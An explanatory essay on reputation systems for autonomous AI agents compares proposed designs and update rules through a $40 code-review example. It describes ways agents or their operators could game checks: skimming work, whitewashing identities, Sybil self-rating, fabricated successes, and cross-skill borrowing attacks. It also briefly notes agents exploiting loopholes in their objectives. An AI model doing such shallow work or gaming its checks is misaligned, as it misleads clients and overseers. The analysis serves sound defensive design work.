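# Non-transferable reputation for autonomous AI agents: how it is meant to work and where it could fail

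## The problem that agent reputation is meant to solve

A reputation system collects reports of how participants behaved in past dealings and shows them to others who are deciding whether to deal with those participants and on what terms. Online marketplaces have run such systems since the 1990s. Researchers and software developers now propose them for autonomous AI agents, which are programs that take on work, hire other programs and handle money with no person approving each step. In one version, an agent's reputation is a lasting record, kept separately for each kind of work, that nobody can sell or give away. The record changes whenever somebody checks the agent's work.

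### A code review between strangers

Suppose a software company runs an agent that writes and merges code. The agent has finished a change to the company's payment module and needs an outside review for security flaws before release. For $40, it hires a reviewing agent that nobody at the company has dealt with before. An hour later, the reviewer reports two minor style problems and no vulnerabilities.

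A lazy reviewer would send that report about any code, so the company can't tell whether it came from a careful review of sound code. The company could pay someone it trusts to review the module again, but then it would not have needed the stranger. If there is a flaw, it may surface months later, when an attacker finds it. By then a lawsuit is hardly practical, because the fee was $40, the people behind the reviewing agent may be anonymous or abroad, and the company would have to prove that a competent review would have caught the flaw.

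A code review is hard to check, even though software is easier to test than most things. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts tasks by how hard and expensive it is to check the outcome. It counts code generation among the tasks that a client can check directly, provided that suitable test cases exist. But a reviewer fails by missing flaws, and if the company already had a test for the missed flaw, it would not have needed the review. For tasks that are hard to check, the paper describes two options, a worker whom the client has strong reason to trust or expensive oversight.

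Economists call this the principal–agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another whose motives differ from its own. Tomašev and his co-authors think that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though agents may exploit loopholes in the objectives they receive. They expect this to change as agents come to act for many different owners with unknown aims. But the shallow review could happen even if the agent had no hidden agenda, simply because somebody chose a cheaper model.

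### Agent, operator, identity, configuration

The word "reviewer" covers several things that can change separately. The agent is the running program that accepts the job, reads the code and sends the report. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and receives its earnings. Its identity is the name, key or token that carries the reputation, which here might be a cryptographic key the agent uses to sign its reports. Its configuration is the model, instructions, tools and memory that determine how it behaves.

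A human freelancer who earns a good reputation usually also does the next job and collects the fee, and cannot easily become somebody else. The operator of a software agent, however, can replace the model and keep the key that identifies the agent, keep the model and discard the key, or run fifty copies under fifty keys. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) build an economic model in which whoever controls an agent may be able to abandon its identity and create another with few consequences for themselves.

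The threat of a damaged reputation mainly influences the operator, because the operator receives the earnings and decides which model to pay for and how long it may spend on a job. It also influences the agent's own choices only if the agent is configured to take later jobs into account.

### The reputation loop

The mechanism runs in a circle, and it starts with conduct: the reviewing agent reads the payment module closely, or it skims.

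The next step is a validation point, a moment when a validator (a person, program or agent) checks the agent's work and the result changes the agent's reputation. The company might pay a human specialist to redo one review in twenty, a scanner might run over the merged code, or a bug report in the fourth month might expose what the review missed. Tomašev and colleagues treat verification as the event that turns a provisional result into a settled one, on which payment, the reputation update and the assignment of liability all depend. They also want errors discovered after the dispute period to change the agent's reputation, even when the client can no longer recover any money.

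Some of these checks are worth more than others. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) is a conceptual framework for markets in debugging, patching and security auditing. It ranks static analysis (inspecting code without running it) below automated tests, and automated tests below review by an expert who is trying to break the code.

The result goes onto the record, which combines a score with track-record depth, the amount of evidence behind that score. Gatta and colleagues model the volume of work that clients entrust to an agent as a function *v*(*F*, *M*), where *F* is the level of the reputation and *M* its maturity, and assume that *v* rises with both. An agent that scores 95% after four hundred reviews should therefore get more work than one with the same score after four.

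Another client then reads the record and decides whether to choose the agent. Tomašev and his co-authors call the public history reputation and use the word trust for the private threshold that a client sets for a particular job, so the same record may be good enough for fixing a typing error but not for work on a payment module. In their scheme, the record can also change the terms under which an agent works. An agent with a poor record faces mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a good record works with little intervention.

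When an agent is selected, its operator earns income, and the prospect of earning more gives the operator a reason to pay for a close reading next time.

Reputation works only if clients check an agent's work and future clients read the record. Without checks, the record fills with meaningless praise, and even an accurate record has no effect on anyone's income if nobody reads it. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003), a survey of early online feedback systems, observes that sellers care about feedback mainly to the extent that they expect it to affect their future profits. It can affect those profits only if enough present customers report and enough future ones hear about it. The survey also cites a theoretical result that reputation induces no cooperation when participation is below some minimum, and that cooperation appears abruptly above it. A young market in agents,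 with few clients and fewer reports, could well be below that minimum.

### Screening and discipline

A record can improve matters in two ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

Screening helps clients pick good agents. If some reviewing agents run on models that can spot security flaws, others do not, and no operator ever changes anything, clients can still use records of past results to gradually move to the agents that find flaws. This works as long as past results predict later ones, even if nobody cares about the future.

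Discipline makes an agent behave better because it has future work to lose. For example, a single agent might be able to do either a thorough review, which costs its operator $15 in computing, or a skim, which costs $1. The client cannot tell them apart at the time. If the job is a one-off, skimming saves the operator $14. If the result may end up on a record, skimming also puts income from later reviews at risk, so the operator has to weigh the $14 against the value of that work and the likelihood of a check. Dellarocas explained that this can affect behaviour even in a deal that will never recur, because a trader's behaviour towards one partner, once public, can affect how the whole community treats that trader afterwards. The company in the example needs this effect because it may hire the reviewer only once.

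Now suppose that a market introduces records and the average review gets better. Clients may have moved to better agents, or the same agents may have started to work harder. Only the second finding would show that a record keeps agents honest. (Discipline in turn does nothing for an agent that is trying its best with a weak model.)

The two functions also fail in different circumstances. Screening fails when the agent behind the record has changed, so that its past no longer predicts its behavior. Discipline fails when the operator has little future business to lose, because it is about to leave the market or can easily start afresh. A good reputation can also put discipline under strain. In the model by Gatta and his co-authors, it attracts more valuable work, which increases how much can be taken in a single act of cheating.

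### Persistent, capability-scoped, non-transferable

A persistent record outlasts the job, and the operator cannot shed it. Without persistence, an operator can drop an agent's identity once its reputation is damaged and return under a new one. This is called whitewashing. In 2003, Dellarocas described the full cycle, in which someone builds a good reputation, exploits it by cheating others, disappears, and comes back with a clean record.

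Permanent storage does not solve this, because a public ledger can preserve every bad review under a key that nobody uses any more. Gatta and colleagues make the same point about blockchains in general, where histories are public but new identities are often easy to create. They add, however, that even if a new key is free, its owner has to win clients again from a low base and loses work in the meantime.

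Capability-scoped reputation keeps a separate record for each kind of work. Without this separation, an agent can win jobs it cannot do because it has done well at other kinds of work. Chishti and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92%, which automated tests confirmed. Agent β has completed only 50 debugging tasks, with a success rate of 88%, but it has also completed 30 security audits with a success rate of 85%, which human experts checked. A single overall score would probably rank α higher. The framework would ignore both agents' debugging work and rank β higher.

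*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain-based market, gives a similar example of an agent with a high reputation for code review and a low one for creative writing. Both works assert that skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at another, but neither example shows how weak it is. Scoping reputation to narrower categories also leaves the client with a shorter record to judge by. Agent β has done 80 jobs, but the client may count only 30 of them.

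The holder of a non-transferable reputation cannot sell, lend or give it to another agent or owner. Without this restriction, a careless operator can buy a reputation that a careful one earned. The restriction doesn't limit who can read the record, so a client on a different marketplace could still consult the reviewing agent's history.

None of these properties rules out a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities to rate itself, harm rivals or gain influence. The operator of the skimming reviewer could register forty client agents and have each commission a trivial review and report complete satisfaction. The resulting record would be persistent, specific to code review and non-transferable, but worthless as evidence of the reviewer's quality. Gatta et al. note that such attacks are easier with software than they were for human cheats, because the false identities can be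 created and coordinated automatically. The same method can be used against competitors. Tomašev et al. list among the threats to such markets a client that commissions genuine work and then falsely reports that it failed, in order to drive a rival out.

### Contracts, deposits and supervisors

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, made an early case for reputation among AI agents. It presents reputation as one answer to commitment problems, in which cooperation fails because nobody can make a credible promise. Its example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Talking does not help, because the players already know everything relevant. The reviewer's promise to read the code carefully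 has the same weakness, because a careless reviewer would make it too.

The agenda lists several kinds of device that can make such a promise believable, given some social infrastructure: reputation, a trusted central authority, contracts, and hardware or software that binds its user. Reputation gives the agent a valuable asset to put up as collateral, even in a brief encounter. If the agent cheats a client, the reputation loses its value to the agent but, unlike ordinary collateral, does not pass to the client, so it can serve as security without being transferable.

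A court can enforce an ordinary contract for code review only if it can establish a breach and reach the defendant. Bakos and Dellarocas (2002), in *Cooperation Without Enforcement?*, asked whether online reputation might assure quality more efficiently than litigation, as information technology made feedback easy to collect and spread. A contract that a program executes automatically needs no court, but somebody still has to tell the program whether the review was good.

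Deposits also depend on a check. Under staking and slashing, the agent or its operator deposits money and forfeits it only if a validator finds misconduct. This can deter a newcomer with no reputation to lose, which is an advantage over a reputation record. But Gatta et al. point out that a larger deposit makes honest operation more expensive, and so may affect how much effort an honest agent puts in.

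A central platform can verify who an operator is, keep the history, and exclude the operator after misconduct. Dafoe and colleagues accept that a central authority can often improve a reputation system. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries of agents would scale, and warn that a central coordinator is a single point of failure and can oversee only a limited amount at once. Their argument about scale is inconclusive, because eBay ran its own feedback system with 49.7 million registered users at the start of 2003, according to Dellarocas. The case for decentralised records is stronger where agents from many organisations interact and no single platform has authority over them all.

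Current proposals combine these devices. Tomašev and his co-authors would hold the payment in escrow, require a deposit from the worker, send disputes to a panel, and keep a reputation record. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agents that has been live since January 2026, combines reputation from client feedback with more demanding methods such as repeating the work with money at stake, cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware. Protection is meant to increase with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. The $40 code review is hard to place on that scale because its fee is close to the price of a pizza, but a missed flaw in a payment module could cost far more.

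## What the design proposals specify

Most designs for agent reputation have not been built, so they show what their designers want it to do. The idea of a reputation that its owner cannot sell comes from *Decentralized Society* (Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, 2022), which proposed non-transferable tokens that would store a person's credentials on a blockchain and left many of the details to experimentation. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025), a working paper, adapted these tokens to AI agents and describes its own framework as "purely theoretical". Chishti et al. and Tomašev et al. also present frameworks that they have not built.

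Ruan and Zhang (2026) come closer to a test in *AgentCity*. They designed an economy in which agents share resources and bid for work, and they preregistered 25 hypotheses about it. Their main experiments are still running, and they have completed only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. Both work at the NetX Foundation. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, describes a wider NetX framework with its own token, so the design comes from an organisation with a product to promote.

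*ATEP* (Stone, 2026) specifies a "passport" of past work that an agent can carry between marketplaces. Stone, who works at SwarmSync.AI, names a reference implementation but reports no test of whether the passport identifies reliable agents. The specification is an individual draft with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It expires in March 2027 and can be cited only as "work in progress", according to its notice.

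| Proposal | What the record is attached to | Who writes to it | How it is divided by kind of work | What a good record unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weyl and colleagues | An account | Other accounts, or the holder | Separate credentials | Loans without collateral, voting power |
| Chaffer | An agent | Panels of people and agents, automated data feeds | Separate certificates | Restricted data, risky tasks, voting power |
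| Ruan and Zhang | An agent with a registered human owner | Verification software, with human override | One score, combined with a capability match | More work, higher pay |
| Chishti and colleagues | An agent | Validators, under a stated method | One "card" for each kind of work | Jobs, access, lower deposits |
| Tomašev and colleagues | An agent's digital identifier | Clients, other agents, certifying bodies | A portfolio of credentials | Autonomy, permissions |
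| Stone | A marketplace's entry for an agent | The marketplace | One overall tier, plus badges | Permissions, lower escrow |

### What the record is attached to

Weyl and colleagues call an account that holds non-transferable tokens a Soul, and the tokens soulbound. A university might issue one to a graduate, or a lender might issue one to a borrower and replace it with proof of repayment when the borrower repays the loan. The tokens are public and the issuer may be able to revoke them, but the holder cannot transfer them. A borrower therefore can't hide an unpaid loan by moving its token to another account, and a borrower who opens a new account has no credentials for getting another loan.

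However, this ties the token to an account, not to a person, so someone could still sell the whole account by handing over its private key. The proposed deterrent is community recovery, which lets people from the holder's employers, clubs and other communities vote to restore the holder's control of the account. A buyer would then risk losing the account after paying for it. Recovery depends on people who know the holder and can confirm who is asking, for instance by meeting in person. A code-reviewing agent has no such acquaintances, although its operator might.

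Chaffer attaches an AgentBound Token to the agent itself, as a kind of birth certificate that also records its performance. Chaffer also raises the possibility that a logistics agent could lease its safety certificate to a delivery fleet for a fee, while remaining liable for the fleet's conduct. The agent would still own the certificate, but the reputation would no longer be non-transferable, because the fleet's customers would be relying on a safety record that a different agent had earned.

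AgentCity ties every agent to a human owner at registration, along with any tool or sub-agent the agent creates. The owner bears the penalties, and a human panel can freeze all of the owner's agents at once. But the reputation score belongs to the individual agent, and each new agent starts at 0.5, halfway up the scale. An owner whose reviewer agent has fallen to 0.3 could be better off registering a new reviewer and paying the entry deposit again, unless the panel noticed and stepped in.

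None of these ties shows which model is doing the work. As a partial remedy, *The Agent Economy* includes watermarks that an agent could use to prove it runs a particular model.

### Who may write to the record

Soulbound tokens can be self-certified, like the entries on a CV, but Weyl and colleagues expect them to be most useful when someone else issues them. Tokens issued by others record successes better than failures, since a careless reviewer has no reason to ask a client for a token that records a missed flaw. *The Agent Economy* adds negative credentials, which are signed statements that an agent misbehaved.

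Ruan and Zhang's proposal has the strictest rule about money. Checks on an agent's work determine its score, and the payment system never changes that score. An agent cannot buy or trade reputation, or gain it merely by being profitable. Human adjudicators can change a score by hand. Money can still help indirectly, because an operator with savings can bid low, win more jobs and collect more good results.

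Chishti and colleagues specify that every check produces an entry, called an "evidence event", with seven fields: the agent, the task, the verification regime, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and an integrity field for later disputes, reversals and penalties. The regime sets out which properties the validator examined, by what method, and what counted as success. A client could then look up how many security audits an agent had passed under expert review, instead of relying on a general success rate.

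The AgentReputation framework has three layers. Clients, agents and validators do business in a functional layer. A reputation layer collects the evidence, turns it into scores and uses the scores to make decisions. A storage layer keeps the bulky evidence off the blockchain and records cryptographic fingerprints of it on the blockchain. Signed logs alone would show who wrote an entry, but whoever kept the logs could still delete entries. The blockchain is meant to prevent any one participant from controlling the history.

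In ATEP, the marketplace calculates the record from its own session logs, which it may add to but not edit. An operator therefore can't erase failures, but any trivial jobs it commissioned from its own agent would also count. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting agents' payments, describes ERC-8004 as having one registry for feedback and another for requests for independent verification.

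Subcontracting makes it harder to know who should write the entry. If agent A hires B, and B passes part of the job to C, A may have no way to observe C. Tomašev and colleagues would have B check C's work and send A a signed report. A then has to trust B's ability to check, which a third party could certify.

### What a good record unlocks

In Chaffer's proposal, an agent stakes its token to access a restricted resource. A trading agent might stake a "market-compliant" token to receive live stock-exchange data. If it manipulated the market, it would forfeit part of the stake, and repeated offences would lead to a temporary ban. Staked tokens also carry votes on how the system is run, and Chaffer suggests these votes should fade when the holder stops contributing. For a client considering a reviewer that has been inactive for a year, the certificate itself would also need to count for less.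 AgentReputation does something like this by giving recent checks more weight.

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "graduated authority" for their looser caps and oversight for agents with good records. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent with a score above a threshold could earn standing permission to use common tools and data. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, even an agent with a good score would get access only for the duration of the task, and in some cases only after a person approved it. An agent that subcontracted part of a task could pass on only the access that part required. If the agent's score suddenly dropped, software would immediately cancel its access and any access it had passed down the chain.

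ATEP has four tiers. An agent starts as Unverified and becomes Basic after 10 sessions, Verified after 50 if it has a cryptographic key, and Trusted after 200 if the marketplace's staff approve. In the reference settings for web-browsing agents, an Unverified agent can only read pages, a Verified one can log in, and only a Trusted one can make purchases. The tier also affects escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the work passes. The two lower tiers require full escrow. Stone suggests reducing it to about 80% for Verified agents and 50% for Trusted ones, and making verification optional for Trusted agents.

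The session thresholds have a serious weakness because they count failures as well as successes. Under the reference algorithm, an agent with a key could fail its first fifty jobs and still become Verified, which would qualify it for lower escrow. The passport would show its success rate of zero, but that rate would not affect its tier. Agents never lose a tier automatically, although an administrator can demote them. Verification is also optional at the top tier, which adds to the problem by removing validation points for the only agents allowed to spend money.

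### From registration to a high-value job

Ruan and Zhang specify AgentCity in enough detail to follow a new code-reviewing agent through it. The operator registers the agent under a human owner and deposits a stake, and the agent starts with a score of 0.5. A software company would help fund a project rather than hire the agent directly. The agents would vote on how to divide the project into tasks, each with a budget, a deadline, a list of required capabilities and a quality threshold. Suppose one task is a security review with a budget of $40.

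Agents now bid for the review, and the system gives each bid a score:

0.6 × (reputation × capability match) + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

Suppose also that an established rival with a reputation of 0.9 bids $36, and that both agents match the task perfectly. The rival scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The newcomer, with its reputation of 0.5, has to bid less than $12 to beat that. Thorough reviews still cost $15 in computing, so the newcomer can win only at a price that doesn't cover them. Its operator has to accept the loss as an investment in reputation, or let the agent skim and hope that nobody notices. A limit on market concentration helps newcomers a little, because it is meant to stop any one agent from taking more than about 63% of the tasks when at least fifteen compete.

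Suppose the newcomer bids $11, wins, and reads the code carefully. Before anyone evaluates the review, the agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log, so that it cannot rewrite the log afterwards. Software compares the agent's behaviour with its normal pattern and freezes the job if something looks wrong. At the validation point, software can compare fingerprints if the output should be the same every time. For high-value tasks, several agents repeat the work and compare results, and disputed results go to a person. A code review has no single correct text, so comparing fingerprints would not work. A human check would be better, but could easily cost more than the $40 budget.

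The result of the check raises or lowers the agent's reputation, which affects its pay. Rewards range from 25% below the standard rate for agents with the lowest reputation to 25% above it for those with the highest. A common treasury pays for the bonuses. By Ruan and Zhang's figures, the treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700 at the default settings, so its human managers would have to change the settings to keep it solvent.

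After a run of good results, the agent wins a job reviewing the company's whole payment system. Because the job is valuable, other agents now review the same code. If the agent skims, the others may report flaws that it missed. But if they all run on the same model, they may all miss the same flaw, and their agreement would make the code look sound. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that detection gets worse when the agents repeating a task share a model.

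The operator's stake must also be large enough to deter cheating. In AgentCity, the probability of detection multiplied by the amount forfeited has to exceed the profit from cheating. If the operator could gain $500 by cheating and had a 25% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be more than $2,000. This condition doesn't include reputation. The stake is supposed to deter cheating on the current job, while reputation affects how much work the agent gets later and what it earns.

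### Where the designs disagree

If the reviewer had earned its high score mostly by fixing formatting, AgentCity would still use that single score in the bidding for the payment-system review. The capability match is supposed to correct for this, but somebody has to find out what each agent can do. The planned experiment avoids this problem because its simulation assigns capabilities to the agents at random.

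In Chishti and colleagues' design, the formatting work would not count, because the policy engine (software that applies the market's rules) consults only the agent's reputation card for security audits. It uses the card to rank bidders, set their access and decide how closely to check them. In their audit example, if agent α, the experienced debugger, had also completed ten security audits that only automated scanners had checked, the policy engine could reject α or require a large deposit. It would require only a standard deposit from agent β, because experts had checked β's thirty audits.

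The drawback is that every agent becomes a newcomer again when it tries a new kind of work. For newcomers, Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits, jobs in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage) or demonstration tasks, and they leave the right balance to future research. They also note that there is no standard vocabulary for describing what a check covered. Without one, two marketplaces could disagree about whether a review of a payment module and a review of a blockchain program belong on the same card.

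With signed credentials, a market doesn't need a central list of categories. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a client searching for an agent with a credential in translating legal documents, issued by a reputable AI consortium. They favour a portfolio of such credentials over a simple ledger of results, partly because an agent could inflate its record in a ledger by accepting only easy jobs. But clients then have to decide which issuers to trust, and issuers can be careless.

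The designs also differ on whether an agent should be able to take its record to another marketplace. Stone wants to spare an agent with 1,000 successful sessions on one platform from starting at zero on the next. In ATEP, the first platform signs the passport and the second checks the signature. The signature proves who issued the figures, but it can't show how difficult the jobs were or how well anyone checked them. Stone therefore advises the second platform to treat imported figures as advisory, and allows it to require a probation period, such as five local sessions. Stone also advises checking that the passport is less than a day old, since an agent might present one issued before a series of failures. AgentCity keeps its scores within one economy, where every agent faces the same rules. This makes the scores easier to compare, but an agent that joined a second such economy would start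 again at 0.5.

The proposals differ even more on whether people or programs should do the checking. Tomašev and colleagues would split a job until each part was easy to verify, for example with automated tests. That is a sensible default, but it suits security reviews badly because a flaw may arise from the way two sound pieces of code interact. Chishti and colleagues, who give the most weight to expert review, warn that experts disagree and that validators may collude with the agents they check. They therefore propose assigning validators at random and tracking each one's reliability.

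Chaffer would have mixed panels of people and highly rated agents, all staking their own tokens. In ATEP, an agent can complete 200 sessions before a person has to review it. Ruan and Zhang automate the routine checks and leave the final decision to a panel of at least five people. They acknowledge that no outside body reviews the panel's decisions.

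## How a reputation score is updated

All of these designs need a rule for calculating a new score from the old score and a new result. Several of the rules researchers now apply to AI agents date from the early 2000s, when online auctions and file-sharing networks had the same problem.

### Counting successes and failures

The simplest is the Beta rule, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online trade. After *s* successes and *f* failures, an agent's score is

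(1 + *s*) ÷ (2 + *s* + *f*)

A new agent starts at 0.5, and an agent with seven successes and one failure scores (7 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.80. The score is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1. The curve starts flat because every rate is treated as equally plausible, and each result shifts and usually narrows it. Starting with a flat curve has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every agent's record.

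The width of the curve depends on how many jobs the agent has done. An agent with one success in two jobs and an agent with 100 in 200 both score 0.5, but the standard deviation (roughly, how far off the estimate is likely to be) is 0.22 for the first and 0.04 for the second. A market that publishes only the score leaves out this information.

A client who is only partly satisfied can split a report between success and failure, such as half of each. Reports from different clients are added together. Jøsang and Ismail assumed that these reports are independent and that no agent can change its identity.

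The rule also assumes that each agent has a fixed probability of success, as *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) points out. The order of the results therefore doesn't affect the score. An agent that failed its first ten jobs and passed the next ninety has the same score as one that passed its first ninety and failed the next ten.

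### Old results and thin records

A forgetting factor relaxes the assumption that an agent's behavior is stable. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies the old counts of successes and failures by a number λ between 0 and 1. Suppose a code-reviewing agent passes its first 25 checks, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that fails every check. Under the plain Beta rule, it takes 25 failures to bring the score back down to 0.5. With λ = 0.9, the score falls below 0.5 on the seventh failure.

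Forgetting old results limits how much anyone can learn about an agent from its score. With λ = 0.9, the weights of past results (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) never add up to more than ten, so even a flawless agent can't score above 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92, after thousands of jobs. (ElSalamouny and colleagues put the limit at about eight results' worth of certainty, which is too low.) *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiation between language-model agents, uses a score with the same ceiling. The model only counts events in the transcript, and ordinary code then applies a Beta rule with forgetting, which keeps trust between 1/12 and 11/12. With either score, an agent that fails once in a thousand jobs looks much like one that fails once in fifty.

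How to choose λ is also unclear, because the right value depends on how often agents change, and ElSalamouny and colleagues found no method in the literature for estimating it. They suggest modelling the changes directly with a hidden Markov model, in which an agent moves between unseen states, each with its own success rate. This suits an agent that alternates between careful and careless work, but somebody has to estimate the states from what may be a short record.

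Exponential averaging is a cruder way to discount old results. The new score might be 0.9 × the old score + 0.1 × the latest result, so the system needs to store only one number. The formula ignores how many jobs the score is based on. An agent at 0.92 that fails a job falls to 0.83, whether it earned the 0.92 over five jobs or five hundred.

Shrinkage deals with thin records by pulling a score towards a default until enough results have come in:

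score = *c* × average result + (1 − *c*) × default, where *c* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of results, and *k* is the number at which an agent's own results count as much as the default. With *k* = 3, an agent's own results count for half the score after three jobs and 91% after thirty. The default can be 0.5 or the market average. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labour market, builds a community base rate into a discounted Beta rule. It also adds benchmark scores from training to the public record, so an agent that nobody hires can still improve its reputation.

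The market average is a sensible guess at a newcomer's score if newcomers resemble everyone else. But if the average is 0.85, any agent whose score has fallen below that would look better with no record.

### Weighting the raters

So far every report counts the same, but Jøsang and Ismail also describe a version that gives less weight to reports from raters with weaker reputations. By their formula, a good report counts as 0.63 of a success if the rater has five good reports and no bad ones, 0.29 if the rater has three of each, and zero if the rater is unknown. This blocks praise from newly created accounts, but it also ignores reports from honest clients that have just joined.

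Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, took the idea further for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were flooding the system with fake files. Each participant *i* subtracts its bad downloads from *j* from its good ones, sets any negative total to zero, and divides by the sum of its totals for everyone. The result, *c*ᵢⱼ, is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. The system then computes everyone's standing *t* together:

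*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a* × *p*ⱼ

A participant's standing therefore depends on the standing of those who trust it. Because the scores depend on each other, the calculation is repeated until they settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 participants. The last term gives a fixed share *a* of trust to a few participants that the designers trust in advance, such as the network's founders. Without it, a group whose members praise only each other could keep any trust it received.

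In a simulation where 40% of participants formed such a group, 87% of downloads were fake when users chose sources at random. EigenTrust reduced this to about 10%, some of which came from honest users' mistakes.

The crucial assumption is that participants who provide good files also give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues simulated attackers who violated it by providing only good files and using the reputation they earned to vouch for accomplices who provided only fakes. Together they had to provide 400 good downloads to get 5,000 fake ones, while attackers who mixed good and fake files themselves had to provide more than 1,000 good downloads for the same result. An excellent code-reviewing agent could similarly vouch for its operator's worse agents.

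EigenTrust also doesn't stop an attacker that sends a virus once in every hundred downloads. Its designers acknowledged this but thought it tolerable where people mostly traded music and films. It would be less tolerable for reviews of payment software. Because each score is a share of a total, a client can't read it as the chance that the next job will go well.

### Debugging and security

The experienced debugger in the example by Chishti and colleagues has 460 successes in 500 debugging tasks, plus ten security tasks that only an automatic scanner checked. Under the Beta rule, its debugging score is 461 ÷ 502, or about 0.92. If the scanner passed all ten security tasks and each pass counts in full, its security score is 11 ÷ 12, also about 0.92, although it rests on ten scanner checks rather than 500 tested bug fixes.

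If the market gives each scanner pass a weight of 0.3, the ten passes count as three successes, and the debugger's security score falls to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. The rival, with an 85% success rate over thirty expert-checked audits, scores 0.83 and ranks first. If the weight were above 0.38, the debugger would rank first instead. Chishti and colleagues order checks by strength but don't assign them weights, so someone would have to use their judgement to set the weight that decides the ranking.

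If the scanner is as likely to pass careless work as careful work, its results contain no information about the agent. Giving those results a low weight doesn't solve the problem, because 100 passes at a weight of 0.3 would still raise the score to 0.97.

Pooling the two scopes gives 464 ÷ 505, which is again 0.92. A client looking for a security auditor would see an excellent record based on 503 tasks, of which less than 1% concerned security. The pooled score also changes little after new failures. If the agent failed its next ten security tasks under full expert review, the pooled score would drop to 0.90, while a separate security score would drop to 0.27.

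Scoring each scope separately leaves fewer results behind each score, though. When agents have only ten results each in a scope, the one with the best score may have just been the luckiest.

Partial borrowing is a compromise in which an agent's results in one scope count a little toward its scores in related scopes. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied a simple version in which the score for a skill is a weighted average of all the agent's results. Results in the skill itself have a weight of 1, results in related skills have a smaller weight, such as 0.1, and unrelated results have a weight of 0.

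A simulation tested this with twelve agents and four skills, which were split into two groups of related skills. It measured how far the chosen agent's ability fell short of the best available agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. When agents differed a lot and had only one result per skill, the average shortfall was 0.176 with separate scopes and 0.107 with borrowing between skills. The advantage of borrowing shrank as results accumulated, and borrowing between skills that were in fact unrelated made the choices slightly worse.

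Xia and Wang's real data suggest that scoping itself brings a small gain. They took published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps such as messages, payments and music. Always using the best overall agent gave an average score of 0.743, and using the best agent for each app gave 0.784. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.01. They picked the best agents and scored them on the same runs, so part of the gain may be luck. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and a market with more specialised agents might benefit more.

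Borrowing can have much the same effect as pooling when one scope has far more results than another. At a weight of 0.1, the debugger's 500 debugging tasks would count as 50 results, compared with three from its security work, and its security score would rise from 0.80 to 0.91. A limit on total borrowed evidence would prevent this.

Borrowing evidence from other tasks also lets dishonest operators win work in areas where their agents have no record. Xia and Wang created an attacker with a perfect record in a note-taking app and no record on phone tasks. One fabricated note-taking success was enough to win it the phone tasks, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94. Lowering the borrowing weight didn't help, because when all of an agent's evidence is borrowed, the weight appears in both the numerator and denominator of the average and cancels out, leaving a perfect score.

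That cancellation happens because their formula has no starting values. If it started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as the Beta rule does, one borrowed success at a weight of 0.1 would give a score of only 0.52. The attacker would then need 180 note-taking successes to reach 0.95, which is more work but still feasible if the tasks are trivial.

Estimating from data which skills are related didn't stop the attack either, because honest agents that were good at note-taking also tended to be good at phone tasks. Allowing no borrowing until an agent had at least one direct result in the skill did stop it. However, this rule removes the help when an honest newcomer to the skill needs it most, and Xia and Wang note that an attacker can get round it with one failed attempt at the skill. Under their formula, an agent with 100 note-taking successes and one failed phone task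 would score 0.91 for phone tasks.

### Building a score on trivial work

An agent doesn't need to borrow reputation from another scope if the trivial jobs fall within the same one. Under the plain Beta rule, 18 successes raise a new agent's score from 0.50 to 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95. The agent could earn those successes by reviewing three-line scripts for $1 each, then offer to review a payment module. Its score would be higher than the one the debugger got from 500 tasks.

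Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) uses the term "value imbalance" for the general problem, in which a seller delivers many cheap goods honestly, cheats on a few expensive ones, and loses hardly any reputation.

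A large number of completed jobs can mislead even when nobody is dishonest, because repeated jobs are often too similar to count as separate evidence. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) works through an example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025 for the agent's average performance. Accounting for there being only 20 different tasks almost triples the standard error to 0.073, about what one would expect from fewer than fifty independent results. More runs of the same 20 tasks would barely reduce it.

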